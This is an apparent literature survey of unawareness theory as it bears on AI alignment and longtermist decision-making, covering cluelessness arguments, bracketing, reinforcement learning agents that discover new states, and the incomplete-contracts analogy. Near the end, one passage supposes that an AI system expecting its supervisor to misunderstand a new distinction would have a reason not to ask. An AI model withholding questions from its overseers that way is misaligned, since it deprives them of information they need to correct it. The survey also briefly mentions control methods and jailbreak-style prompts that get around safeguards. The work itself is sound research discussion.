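The agent that defaulted to safety never acted in 300 runs. Under its most pessimistic prior, every intervention would do harm in expectation, and since the agent never tried one, it never received evidence to the contrary. The agent that picked freely started with the same beliefs and eleven options it couldn't rank. By the hundredth step fewer than two remained, and by the end only one. Its score did not differ meaningfully from the precise Bayesian's.

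This environment gives agents feedback that long-run choices lack. Nobody will measure how a grant for AI control affected the whole future before making the next grant. *The Learning Trap* acknowledges this and removes the feedback in a second simulation, where an agent chooses once between two actions with equal and opposite values. Over 200,000 trials, agents that followed a best guess scored an average of 0.001, the same as agents that tossed a coin, and abstaining scored 0. This result was inevitable because the guesses were random and unrelated to the truth. But the essay treats the set-up as a fair model of a single choice with unobservable consequences, and concedes that DiGiovanni is right about such choices.

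A third model restores some feedback. An agent can stay in a familiar domain, which yields 1 per step, or enter an unfamiliar one. With probability p, the unfamiliar domain yields 2 per step. Otherwise, the agent suffers a single loss of 50 and returns to the familiar domain. The agent learns which case holds after one visit. Over T steps, exploring is better than staying if p is greater than 51/(T + 51), which is 0.84 for 10 steps and 0.09 for 500. If the agent's estimates of p range from 0.15 to 0.9 and it has 500 steps, exploring is better at every value in that range. So an agent can sometimes compare two policies even when it can't compare single actions.

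DiGiovanni made three objections in the comments. First, he said he had never claimed that clueless altruists should default to inaction, so the agent that scored 0 was not following his advice. Second, he argued that acting usually reveals some new considerations, whereas the third model works only if acting reveals everything that could change the verdict. Third, he objected that nobody knows how many steps we have. With 100 steps the threshold rises to 0.34, which is inside the agent's range, so an agent that can't tell whether it has 100 steps or 500 can't compare the two policies. dan.pandori replied that new information would at least rule out some options, and that the remaining disagreement was empirical. The essay did not make the judges' shortlist.

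The third model also has the agent always survive a bad discovery and return to its old life, which is too optimistic an assumption for AI safety because a takeover or an extinction might leave no further steps. Safety researchers can get one relevant kind of feedback by testing whether a control method catches an AI system that misbehaves. This helps with part of implementation robustness, but it provides no evidence about whether a future under human control is better than one under rogue AI. The argument from learning therefore mainly helps people who already accept human control as the goal.

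### Acting as if the argument were false

Another response is to bet against the argument. If it is sound, impartial altruism doesn't favour any action over another, so an altruist who follows a best guess doesn't act against any impartial reason. If it is unsound, following the best guess may do an enormous amount of good. An altruist whose best guess is to work on AI safety therefore seems to risk nothing by doing so.

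DiGiovanni answers that there is something to lose, because people have reasons besides the impartial good. Betting on AI safety goes against those reasons if it involves deceiving others or neglecting one's family. He also points out that the instruction to ignore unawareness is ambiguous, since it could mean buying malaria nets, which have well-measured effects, or trying to account for as many speculative considerations as possible.

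One entrant tried to make the instruction definite by assuming from the start that actions rarely make a very large difference. Strong evidence, such as trials of malaria nets, can overcome this assumption, but speculative arguments about changing the course of history can't. The proposal is clear enough to follow, but it discounts most longtermist arguments for AI safety work, which the bet was supposed to justify.

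Thornley's winning essay, with its argument from randomised choices, offers a more limited rule that doesn't require anyone to ignore unawareness. The altruist rules out actions that aren't best under any probability function and chooses one that is uniquely best under at least one function. Aldred and Tremlett quote an objection from Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, who would not let such weak support for an action override other moral views. The objection fits AI safety closely, because continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one function and terrible under another, under which the best action is to leave and campaign for a pause in AI development.

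### Setting aside the effects one is clueless about

Many people think that if we can't tell whether an action's remote effects are good or bad, we should decide based on the effects we can judge. Kollin and colleagues formalize this intuition as a rule called bracketing. They illustrate it with a choice between a charity that prevents malaria and one that grants wishes to critically ill children.

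| Donation | Child at risk of malaria | Critically ill child | Future generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria charity | 10 | 0 | −100 if resources run out, otherwise 50 |
| Wish charity | 0 | 1 | −100 if resources run out, otherwise 50 |

The probability that resources run out is 0.3 if the donor chooses the wish charity. Saving lives might increase the population, which could use up resources or speed up technological progress, so suppose the probability could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8 if the donor chooses the malaria charity. The wish charity then has an expected value of 6 and the malaria charity between −60 and 45, so the two are incomparable. For future generations alone, the wish charity is worth 5 and the malaria charity between −70 and 35. Bracketing sets future generations aside because the donor can't tell which donation is better for them. (Kollin and colleagues use a range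 of 0.3 to 0.8, but then the malaria charity is never better for future generations, so bracketing would not set them aside.) For everyone else, the malaria charity is worth 10 and the wish charity 1, so bracketing favors the malaria charity.

In the simplest version, called bottom-up bracketing, the donor considers each beneficiary separately and leaves out those for whom the comparison is unclear. This can lead to a plainly worse choice. Suppose option A gives Ann 1 unit of benefit for certain and gives 10 to either Ben or Cal, depending on an event whose probability is completely unknown. Option B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever of Ben and Cal gets nothing under A. B produces 20 units in total and A produces 11, whatever happens. But nobody can say which option is better for Ben or which is better for Cal, so bottom-up bracketing counts only Ann and recommends A.

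Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a "top-down" version, which looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom the comparison is clear. Here all three people form such a group, so the rule recommends B. Both versions can still rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, because each comparison may leave out different people. An agent with such a ranking might accept a series of trades that leaves it with a slightly worse version of what it started with. To prevent this, Kollin and colleagues have the agent first rule out any plan that it would have a clear impartial reason to abandon partway through, and then apply bracketing only to the plans that remain.

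They conclude that bracketing favours helping people in the near term, since we are generally more clueless about later effects. AI safety work that aims to shape the far future would lose most of its support. Work that protects people alive today might keep some, because a takeover that killed them would clearly be bad for them. But the doubts about implementation remain, because if we can't tell whether control research raises or lowers the risk of a takeover, we can't tell whether it is better for people alive today.

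The rule also depends on how we divide up the beneficiaries. An entrant under the pseudonym Impartial Partially shared second prize for defending the bottom-up version on the grounds that reasons to help come from individual people, not groups. Andreas Mogensen, another judge, replied that it is not obvious how to pick out the individuals. In the example above, we could use the name "Twiggy" for whoever would receive 20 units under B. A is then certain to be worse for Twiggy, so bottom-up bracketing recommends B after all.

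DiGiovanni helped develop bracketing but, in the judges' comments that Aldred and Tremlett published, he doubts that its best-motivated versions will guide action. A donation to a malaria charity seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others. If the effect on each of them is clear, bracketing doesn't let the donor leave them out, so the donor still has no idea whether the gains outweigh the losses. Safety work that changes who lives in the far future would presumably have the same problem.

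### Reasons that do not depend on all the consequences

DiGiovanni advises acting on the reasons that remain, such as honesty and compassion. These could support some AI safety work. An engineer might refuse to release a system that she believes is dangerous because releasing it would be reckless, even if she has no view about who should settle other galaxies. But such reasons give little guidance on which research to fund. Honesty, for example, is no reason to prefer AI control to interpretability, the study of how AI systems work internally.

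A competition judge raised a further difficulty, which a commenter passed on under Tremlett and Aldred's announcement. Any plausible moral view has to give consequences some weight. For example, other things being equal, we should rescue two drowning children rather than one. Someone who relies on such a view has to explain why those two lives count while the rescue's unforeseeable effects on the far future don't.

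DiGiovanni has since proposed applying bracketing to moral views instead of beneficiaries. A person who gives some weight to several views would set aside any that don't settle what to do and follow the rest. For example, impartial consequentialism with imprecise probabilities doesn't settle whether to kick a puppy, but doing so goes against the person's conscience, so they shouldn't do it. The person could decide the rescue case the same way, using a more limited view about consequences.

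This version's verdict can also change if we split one moral view into two. Someone who gives even a little weight to a view with precise probabilities may also find that its enormous stakes outweigh everything else, which would bring back the longtermist case for AI safety. DiGiovanni thinks the arguments for precise probabilities are too weak to justify giving those stakes so much influence, though he doesn't consider it clearly unreasonable to disagree. He expects his rule to permit a career spent on near-term causes. But if a friend on an AI company's safety team urgently needed strategic advice, he thinks the rule would require him to give the advice that longtermist views recommend, since doing so would set back his other values very little.

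## Learning agents that meet states and actions they had not conceived of

The simulated agents in dan.pandori's essay knew all their possible interventions from the start and only had to learn how valuable each one was. Computer scientists have designed agents that discover new states or actions as they learn. Most of this work is in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

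### Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning researchers usually describe the agent's environment as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability p(s′ | s, a) that this action leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. In the episodic version, the agent takes a fixed number of actions, H, then returns to the starting state for another episode.

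The agent tries to learn Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The value of a state, V(s), is the Q of its best action. The two are related by

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over every state. The standard theory therefore needs a complete list of states. An agent that stores Q as a table with one row per state has no row for a state it has never heard of, so it can't compare its actions there.

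Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, thought that reaching an unknown state was not a serious difficulty for a learning agent. The existing algorithm RMAX assumes that anything it has not tried often enough brings the highest possible reward, so it tries those things and corrects its estimates. It can do this even when an action takes it to a state it did not know about. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, call the problem "completely untouched" in reinforcement learning and do not cite the earlier work, but they analyze the problem in much more detail.

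### The value of a newly met state

Zhu and colleagues define an episodic Markov decision process with growing awareness. The agent starts with a fixed set of actions and a list of some of the states. If an action takes it to an unlisted state, it permanently adds that state to the list.

Zhu and colleagues set the starting values of the new row in the table to the averages of the agent's existing rows, a rule they call noninformative value expansion. They argue that an agent that knows nothing about a state has no reason to treat it as better or worse than average.

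Suppose a robot in a world of three rooms knows of only two, the dock and the corridor. It has estimated Q for turning left and turning right in each, and it keeps an upper estimate of each room's value. An episode has ten steps with a reward of at most 1 per step, so no value can exceed 10. The robot then enters the third room, a storeroom.

| Room | Q for left | Q for right | Upper estimate of value |
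|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Corridor | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Storeroom (new) | 4 | 2.5 | 8 |

On this first visit, the robot turns left because left has the higher average. After the episode, it adds the averages to the table and starts correcting them from experience.

The learning algorithm adapts upper confidence bound momentum Q-learning. In a listed state, the agent takes the action with the highest upper estimate, which is its estimate of Q plus a bonus that shrinks as it tries the action more often. The bonus favors rarely tried actions until the agent has evidence against them. The "momentum" term corrects for the out-of-date values of later states that the agent used to score its early experiences.

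This method works only if the upper estimates are at least as high as the true values. Otherwise the agent might dismiss a good state without exploring it. To guarantee this for new states, Zhu and colleagues assume a "homeland condition", under which, with high probability, no undiscovered state is worth more than the average known state. If the true values of the dock and corridor are both 6, the storeroom must be worth no more than 6, so the estimate of 8 is high enough. If the storeroom were worth 9, the estimate would be too low.

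Zhu and colleagues also show that multiplying the average by any number below 1 can break the guarantee, because if every state is worth the maximum, H, any smaller starting value is too low. This is an argument against lower starting values, but not against higher ones. The original algorithm starts every state at H, which can't be too low. An agent without a list of states could do the same by adding a row with the value H whenever it meets a new state. It would then make the same choices as an agent that had listed every state from the beginning, and it would not need the homeland condition.

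### The regret bound

Regret is the total reward that a learning agent loses over T episodes compared with an agent that follows the best policy throughout. With S states and A actions, Zhu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their agent's regret is at most of the order of

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T,

leaving out constants and logarithms. The bound for the original algorithm, which knows all the states, has only the first two terms, so the third is the price of unawareness. The bound grows more slowly than T, which means that the average loss per episode tends to zero.

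Zhu and colleagues conclude that their bound matches the best results for agents with full awareness, but this holds only if the number of actions is at least H times the number of states. Otherwise the third term exceeds the first by a factor of √(HS/A), however long the agent trains. With ten steps per episode, 100 states and four actions, that factor is about 16. An agent that started new states at H should avoid the third term, because the original bound would apply to it.

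The proof also assumes that every action in every state has some chance of leading to every other state. If the agent runs for a million ten-step episodes and is allowed a 1 per cent chance of missing a given state, each step must have at least about a 0.0005 chance of leading to that state. The agent then very probably meets the state within its first 1,000 episodes, whatever it does. Zhu and colleagues illustrate their model with a spacecraft that leaves its home planet, but under this assumption any manoeuvre might land it on any other planet. The theorem therefore does not cover places that an agent can reach only by a deliberate series of steps. The paper reports no experiments, so it is unclear how the algorithm performs when its assumptions fail.

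The proof doesn't use reverse Bayesianism, though Zhu and colleagues mention it in their survey of related research and in the title of an appendix. Their algorithm doesn't assign probabilities to states, so it has no probability ratios to preserve. The values of old states do stay the same when a new one appears, but the reason for averaging is ignorance about the new state.

The appendix defines an agent's "awareness confidence" as the negative of the average error in its value estimates, and argues that a discovery lowers it. The robot's estimates of 9 and 7 are wrong by 3 and 1, so its average error is 2. If the storeroom is worth 5, the robot's estimate of 8 for it is wrong by 3, and the average error rises to 2.33. (The inequality in the printed theorem is reversed, so that confidence rises.) Awareness confidence measures how accurate the agent's estimates are, but doesn't provide a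 rule for revising beliefs.

### Searching for a missing action

An agent can arrive in an unknown state by accident, but it can't perform an action it is unaware of. Halpern and colleagues therefore give their agent an "explore" action, which leaves the state unchanged and may reveal a new action. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020) applies the idea to robots, which have an enormous number of possible movements, few of them useful.

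The agent's prospects depend on D(1, t), the probability that the t-th attempt to find a new action succeeds when one remains to be found and all earlier attempts have failed. This probability may rise with t, as when someone looking for the on/off button on a new phone has fewer places left to check. It may fall, as when a mathematician who can't find a proof begins to doubt that there is one.

If D, the chance that attempt t finds a missing action, falls too fast as t grows, the agent may never learn to act well. With D = 1/(t + 1), the chance that the action is still missing after n attempts is 1/(n + 1), which tends to zero. With D = 1/(t + 1)², that chance never drops below one half, so the agent may search forever without success. If D is high enough, a modified version of RMAX learns a nearly optimal policy in a reasonable time, even if the agent doesn't know how many actions are missing.

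The agent has D, its subjective probability of a discovery, from the start. Like Karni and Vierø, Halpern and colleagues do not derive the probability of something new, but they show how much depends on it.

### Learning new concepts from an expert

*Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that can discover whole concepts. The paper's example is a farmer who grows barley and has chosen what seem to be the best seeds and fertiliser. One year many of the crops are deformed. A neighbour explains that a fungus spreads in hot weather and recommends fungicide. The farmer had not thought of either, and probably would not have discovered them just by planting more barley.

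The agent represents its problem as a network of variables, with links showing which variables affect which, and a reward that depends on some of them. The expert, which is also a program, answers the agent's questions and offers advice when the agent has been doing badly. A new yes-or-no variable, such as whether there is fungus, doubles the number of states, so each message from the expert introduces at most one new concept to keep the calculations manageable.

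One of these questions is about the agent's goal. If two outcomes look identical to the agent but bring different rewards, it concludes that its reward depends on something it has left out. It then asks the expert what else affects its reward besides, say, high yield and high protein. The answer might be "bad publicity".

When the agent hears of a new variable, it splits the probability of each hypothesis about what affects what, keeping nine tenths on the old hypothesis and giving one tenth to a version that adds the variable. Suppose it gives 0.6 to "yield depends only on fertiliser" and 0.3 to "yield depends on fertiliser and rain". On hearing of fungus, it lowers these to 0.54 and 0.27, and gives 0.06 and 0.03 to the versions that include fungus. The old hypotheses keep their ratio of two to one, and the probabilities of each old hypothesis and its fungus version add up to the old hypothesis's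 original probability. This is reverse Bayesianism for a refinement, although Innes and colleagues call it "conservativity" and do not cite Karni and Vierø.

They tested the agent on ten random problems, each with 21 yes-or-no variables and so more than two million states. The agent began aware of only two of the variables and received 3,000 pieces of evidence, a mix of trials and messages. The table shows how much less reward per decision its final policy earned, on average, than the best policy. Rewards ranged from 0 to 50, and each figure is averaged over 100 runs.

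| Agent | Problem where the main agent did best | Problem where it did worst |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent, starts with two variables | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Never revises its list of variables | 1.85 | 3.05 |
| Discards its old beliefs at each discovery | 0.78 | 1.44 |
| Knows all 21 variables from the start | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The main agent recovered most of what it would have lost through its initial unawareness. The fully aware agent did better but often took three to eight times as long to run, because it had to consider many more possible links at the start. Very frequent advice didn't help, since each message took the place of a trial. In a separate test on the barley problem, the main agent also found a nearly optimal policy.

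The third row describes a rare experimental test of conservatism about beliefs. The test shows that keeping old beliefs works better than starting again, but not that preserving exact ratios works better than some other revision, because the agent that did worse had also discarded what it had learned about how strongly the variables affected each other. On the easier problem, that agent collected about as much reward during training as the main agent.

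### An agent that suspects its model is incomplete

The agents described so far react to a discovery after it happens. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026), the most recent paper, also considers how an agent should act if it expects to be surprised. It combines causal modelling with the economics of unawareness. Piermont and Vierø had both previously proposed rules for revising beliefs as awareness grows.

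The main example is a story about a governor in colonial India who offered a bounty for dead cobras. People bred snakes for the money, many escaped, and the number of cobras rose. In the governor's model, a bounty leads to hunting, which removes the snakes. Without a bounty, the snake population is 1 and the governor's utility is −2. With a bounty, the population should be 0 and the utility −1, the cost of the payments, so the governor offers it. In reality, breeding raises the population to 2, and the utility is −5.

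The governor had given this result a probability of zero, so he can't use conditionalisation to update his beliefs. Halpern and colleagues therefore include a full set of backup beliefs in their model, which specify what an agent would believe after any evidence, including evidence it had considered impossible. The agent doesn't have to know these backup beliefs in advance. The governor's backup belief is the correct model, so he withdraws the bounty.

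However, an agent with a wrong model will not always be surprised. In another example, an agent considers only two models. In each, one action succeeds 75% of the time and the other 50%, but the models disagree about which action is better. In fact, both actions succeed 50% of the time. Whenever the agent settles on one action, the results favor the model in which the other is better, so the agent keeps switching forever. Every result is possible under both models, so the agent never has a reason to look for a third.

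To represent an agent that suspects its model is incomplete, Halpern and colleagues add two quantities. ξ(a) is the agent's probability that action a will lead to something its models can't explain, and v* is the value it expects from such a surprise. The value of an action is then

ξ(a) v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (the action's ordinary expected value).

The ordinary expected value includes later rewards, but we consider only one period here to make the governor's decision easier to follow. Suppose he thinks the chance of a surprise is 0.3 if he offers the bounty, because it changes people's incentives, and 0.05 if he does nothing.

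| Value of a surprise (v*) | Offer the bounty | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.7 | 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × (−2) = −1.9 |
| −4.8 | −2.14 | −2.14 |
| −10 | −3.7 | −2.4 |

If he expects surprises to be worse than −4.8, he leaves the snakes alone, although he still has no idea that anyone might breed them. A positive v* would make him more willing to experiment. In general, a greater chance of surprise makes an action more attractive only if v* is higher than the action's ordinary expected value.

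Halpern and colleagues do not explain how an agent should set ξ or v*. Their formula uses the same v* for every action, so it can represent a belief that the bounty is more likely to cause a surprise, but not that its surprises would be worse. A low v* would make an AI system cautious, as a low utility for Karni and Vierø's "none of the above" would. The formula would not help DiGiovanni's altruist, who has no grounds for choosing any particular v*.

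### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the reward for a new state. The robot's estimate of 8 for the storeroom is temporary, because the robot receives a reward whenever it acts there and adjusts its estimate. The governor's goal also stays the same after his discovery. Breeding is a new concept to him, but it matters to him only because it affects the number of snakes and the cost of the bounty, which he already cared about.

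Alignment researchers are concerned with cases where no reward signal from the environment settles how an agent's old reward applies to something new. When Armstrong's sorting robot meets a furred red cube, its old reward can be refactored in several ways, and no score shows which one its designers meant. De Blanc's temperature controller faces a similar question in its quantum model. An agent that reads its reward from the environment never has to answer these questions, but de Blanc considered that kind of reward signal unsatisfactory.

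People could supply the missing rewards by judging each new situation as it arises. Until they had judged it, the agent would need a rule for how to act, and a starting value like the robot's could serve as one. But Zhu and colleagues' algorithm is optimistic and tends to try whatever it has the least data on. This is harmless in their model, where each episode lasts H steps and the next starts from the same place. For splintered rewards, Armstrong instead proposes that the agent become more careful as its situation becomes less familiar. An AI system that could do permanent damage would need that kind of caution.

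Innes and colleagues come closest to the alignment problem, because their agent can discover that its goal depends on a concept it lacked and then ask an expert about it. But the agent notices that something is missing only when the environment gives different rewards for outcomes that look the same. The expert already knows the complete reward function and always tells the truth, whereas a human supervisor may never have considered the new concept either. The agent also assigns a reward of zero to any outcome it has no evidence about. This default does little harm if the next trial corrects it, but without a reward signal, the default would be an arbitrary judgement about what people value.

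None of the three main papers addresses how human values should extend to new concepts. Zhu and colleagues mention self-driving cars as an application where unknown states matter, and Innes and colleagues argue that a system making safety-critical decisions should be able to explain them. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø do not discuss AI safety.

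## Whether either field has taken up the results

Three of the four lines of work first appeared on online forums, without peer review. The fourth, on learning agents, began with a peer-reviewed paper that Halpern, Rong and Saxena presented at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2010.

| Line of work | Where it appeared | Peer review | Unawareness theory it cites | Later use |
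|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model splintering | AI Alignment Forum, 2020 | No | Apparently none | Armstrong's own later papers and experiments; a critique by a category theorist |
| Open-minded updatelessness | LessWrong, July 2023 | No | Karni and Vierø; Heifetz, Meier and Schipper; Mahtani; Steele and Stefánsson | Demski's 2024 essay |
| Unawareness argument for cluelessness | Effective Altruism Forum, 2025 | No | Paul and Quiggin, among others | Replies on the same forum, including the 2026 competition entries |
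| Learning agents | Conference paper, 2010; preprint by Zhu and colleagues, 2025 | 2010 paper only | Karni and Vierø; Piermont; Grant and Quiggin (2025 preprint) | A follow-up on robots by Halpern, Rong and Saxena |

Most later use of the results comes from the original researchers or from readers of the same forum. Two of the lines of research also involve some of the same people. Macé and colleagues thank DiGiovanni for comments on their draft, and two of them, Clifton and Kollin, later co-wrote the paper on bracketing. DiGiovanni's argument is therefore weak evidence that outsiders noticed the earlier proposal.

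### Citing a theory and using it

Reference lists are an imperfect guide to influence. Zhu and colleagues cite three papers by Karni and Vierø and an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after unforeseen events, but their algorithm uses none of this work. They also say that researchers have applied reverse Bayesianism in epistemology, but the paper they cite, by Carlos Zednik and Frank Jäkel, has nothing to do with awareness growth. It is about "Bayesian reverse-engineering", a research strategy in cognitive science that starts from a Bayesian model of behaviour and works back to the mechanisms that might produce it. Innes and colleagues, by contrast, use reverse Bayesianism without citing the economists who proposed it.

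The related-literature section of the 2026 paper by Halpern and colleagues covers causal inference, the psychology of causal learning and economic models of agents with false beliefs. For belief revision under unawareness, it cites Karni and Vierø, Piermont, and an earlier paper by Halpern and Piermont. It mentions no alignment research, but this does not show that Halpern and colleagues were unaware of any, since it also leaves out the 2010 paper on learning agents, which Halpern co-wrote.

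Uptake of the forum posts is harder to trace, because academic databases cover them poorly and their readers often respond in comments. AI companies may also use an idea without publishing on it. A lack of citations is therefore weaker evidence that Armstrong's proposal has not been taken up than it would be for a journal article.

### What economists have written since

Burkhard Schipper is the economist most likely to have connected the two fields, since Macé and colleagues used a type of game he helped invent and thanked him for his comments. Two of his papers from 2025 are on topics close to alignment.

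In the February 2025 version of his paper on sampling, Schipper writes that good rules for predicting novelties matter greatly to humanity, because novelties can destroy it as well as benefit it. He cites Nick Bostrom's comparison of human invention to drawing balls from an urn, and thinks his theory could help researchers who study existential risk by letting them interpret their subjective estimates as bets. His introduction then lists fields that have applied the theory of unawareness, from finance to electoral campaigning, but not AI.

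The same introduction cites Mahtani, Roussos, Steele and Stefánsson, and de Canson, whose paper was only a year old, so philosophical work on reverse Bayesianism reached at least one leading economist quickly. The introduction does not mention open-minded updatelessness, but that is a proposal about commitments and has little bearing on a paper about sampling.

The October 2025 paper by Francetich and Schipper is closer to alignment, because its subject is a principal who hires an agent and has not thought of everything the agent knows. Their examples are a government buying a weapons system and a professor having her house remodelled. They also survey several related models:

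- Auster and Pavoni study an agent who knows of actions the principal has not considered, and find that the agent reveals only the extreme ones.
- Piermont designs a procedure in which a decision maker offers an expert a new contract after each revelation, so that the expert has a reason to keep revealing.
- Pram and Schipper have a mediator collect what each party is aware of, share it with everyone, and let them revise their reports.

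Alignment researchers who want a system to tell its supervisor about new distinctions could start from these models, but they would have to replace the payments that motivate the human agents. The introduction does not mention AI.

### A grant from a funder of AI safety

The fields have one financial link. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) acknowledges a grant to Halpern from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of the research on AI safety.

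Their paper models a person who can reason about her own unawareness. She gives some probability to situations that contain "shadow propositions", vague stand-ins for things she has not conceived of. When she becomes aware of something new, she matches it to one of the shadows, rules out any situation that had no shadow for it to match, and conditionalises on the rest.

Becoming aware of something can change a person's beliefs about other matters. Suppose someone is 80 per cent sure that she has thought of everything relevant, in which case a colleague is behaving irrationally. In the remaining 20 per cent, the colleague may have a good reason that she has missed. If she then becomes aware of a relevant fact, she can rule out the first case, and the colleague seems more likely to be rational. She had already considered both possibilities, "rational" and "irrational", but their relative probability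 has changed. Reverse Bayesianism requires it to stay the same, so Halpern and Piermont reject that rule for people who reason in this way. An AI system that reasoned like this would treat the discovery of one missing concept as a reason to doubt its model more generally.

Halpern and Piermont apply the model to restaurants that can choose whether to display a hygiene rating. Suppose a diner who has never heard of ratings thinks a restaurant has quality 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼. The diner will pay up to the expected quality, which is 1.75. If a restaurant of quality 2 displays its rating and the diner understands the scale, the diner will pay 2. But the diner might assume that there are only two ratings, the lower covering qualities 1 and 2. The diner will then pay only 1⅓, so the restaurant would have done better not to display its rating.

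If an AI system asks its supervisor about a splintered reward, the supervisor could likewise misunderstand the distinction the system is raising. A system that predicts this would have another reason not to ask.

Halpern and Piermont do not discuss alignment. In their acknowledgements, they list the Open Philanthropy grant alongside grants from the US National Science Foundation and the US Army, but do not say what it was for. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, therefore supported a researcher who worked on unawareness, but this does not show that it saw unawareness theory as useful for alignment.

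### Philosophers and the long-run future

Academic philosophers have discussed unawareness in connection with longtermism, but much of this work predates DiGiovanni's sequence. The Global Priorities Institute, which hosted Roussos's talk in 2021, raised the subject twice in its November 2024 research agenda. In March 2025, the philosopher David Thorstad wrote a blog post about unawareness as a problem for longtermists. Greaves and MacAskill reply to the problem in a short section of their chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025), but they had already given their main answers in the 2021 version.

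These works show that philosophers recognise the problem, but not that they accept DiGiovanni's solution. The clearest academic response to the argument itself came through the 2026 competition, where the philosopher Andreas Mogensen was a judge and published comments on the entries. That response concerns how altruists should compare their options, and it has not led to a new way of training or controlling AI systems.

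### A borrowing that spread further

Alignment researchers had more success borrowing from a neighbouring part of economics, the theory of incomplete contracts. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare an AI system's reward function to a worker's contract. An ideal contract would state what the worker receives for every action in every possible state of the world. They argue that nobody can write a reward function that complete, for many of the same reasons that nobody can write such a contract.

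Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around the vase, because law and custom add terms that the contract leaves out. If she broke it, she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job, or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that researchers build systems that can consult such norms to fill the gaps in their rewards.

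They also draw practical lessons from the economics of incentives. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom had shown that strong rewards for a task that is easy to measure can pull effort away from tasks that are harder to measure. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may neglect creative problem-solving. The designers of a self-driving car can easily reward fast arrival but find it hard to reward consideration for other drivers, so they may get better results by rewarding fast arrival less than they could.

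Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge unawareness directly in their paper, writing that people may be unable to "predict or even imagine all possible states of the world". But this is only one of several reasons they list for why contracts are incomplete, along with the cost of drafting, facts that a court cannot verify and plans to renegotiate later. For the failure to think of everything, they cite Herbert Simon and Oliver Williamson on bounded rationality, the idea that people have limited powers of reasoning. They pair this failure with the problem of "negative side effects" in AI. They also cite Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole's 1999 paper on unforeseen contingencies, but for events that the parties cannot describe clearly enough to put in a contract.

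They borrowed the observation that people overlook possibilities, but no formal model of unawareness or rule for revising beliefs. Their remedy works best when a designer has overlooked something that other people already understand. The robot's designer forgot about vases, but society already has norms about breaking them. The designers of de Blanc's temperature controller had no such norms to consult about how to value quantum states.

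### How far the contract analogy has travelled

The paper appeared in the proceedings of the 2019 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. Other researchers soon adopted the analogy. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) explains it at length and treats a misspecified reward as the counterpart of an incomplete contract.

*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) applies incomplete contracting to large language models. It defines a contract as an action by the model and the reward for that action. Developers usually derive the reward from human comparisons between pairs of answers, which cover only a small share of the situations the model will meet. Stanczak and colleagues attribute several familiar failures to the resulting gaps, including prompts that get around a model's safeguards and answers that are long because length earned a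 higher score. Gillian Hadfield is one of the 17 authors, so the paper partly continues her earlier work. The paper calls the implications of incomplete contracting for language models "underexplored", seven years after the original proposal.

A more independent citation of the 2019 conference paper appears in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, by Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025). They argue that AI systems should approximate the agreements that the affected people would reach under ideal conditions, and should use less demanding approximations when a decision does not justify the effort. The "contracts" in their theory are agreements between people with different values, not rewards that a designer gives to a system. Their theory draws more on moral philosophy and cognitive science than on the economics of incomplete contracts. Matija Franklin also led the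 2023 primer on concept extrapolation, so at least one researcher has worked on both splintering and a project that cites the contract literature.

Publication at a conference probably helped by giving academic authors a standard reference to cite. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the 2010 paper on learning agents was also published at a conference, and Zhu and colleagues did not cite it.

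The contract analogy was also easier to use. Most readers know what a contract is and have seen one fail to cover something. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield could match each reason for incompleteness to a problem AI researchers had already named, so readers needed no new mathematics. A reader of *Open-minded updatelessness* has to accept an unusual theory of choice and then follow a game with several trees. Armstrong's formalism leaves "natural" undefined, and the algorithm meant to replace this condition is proprietary, so other researchers cannot build on it directly.

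The analogy's spread is also limited evidence of uptake, because the analogy is easy to use. Researchers can describe a misspecified reward as an incomplete contract without changing how they train a system, but they get little use from reverse Bayesianism or a generalized game unless they work through it. The contract paper has also had more time to collect citations than the forum posts, the earliest of which, Armstrong's, came out two years after it.
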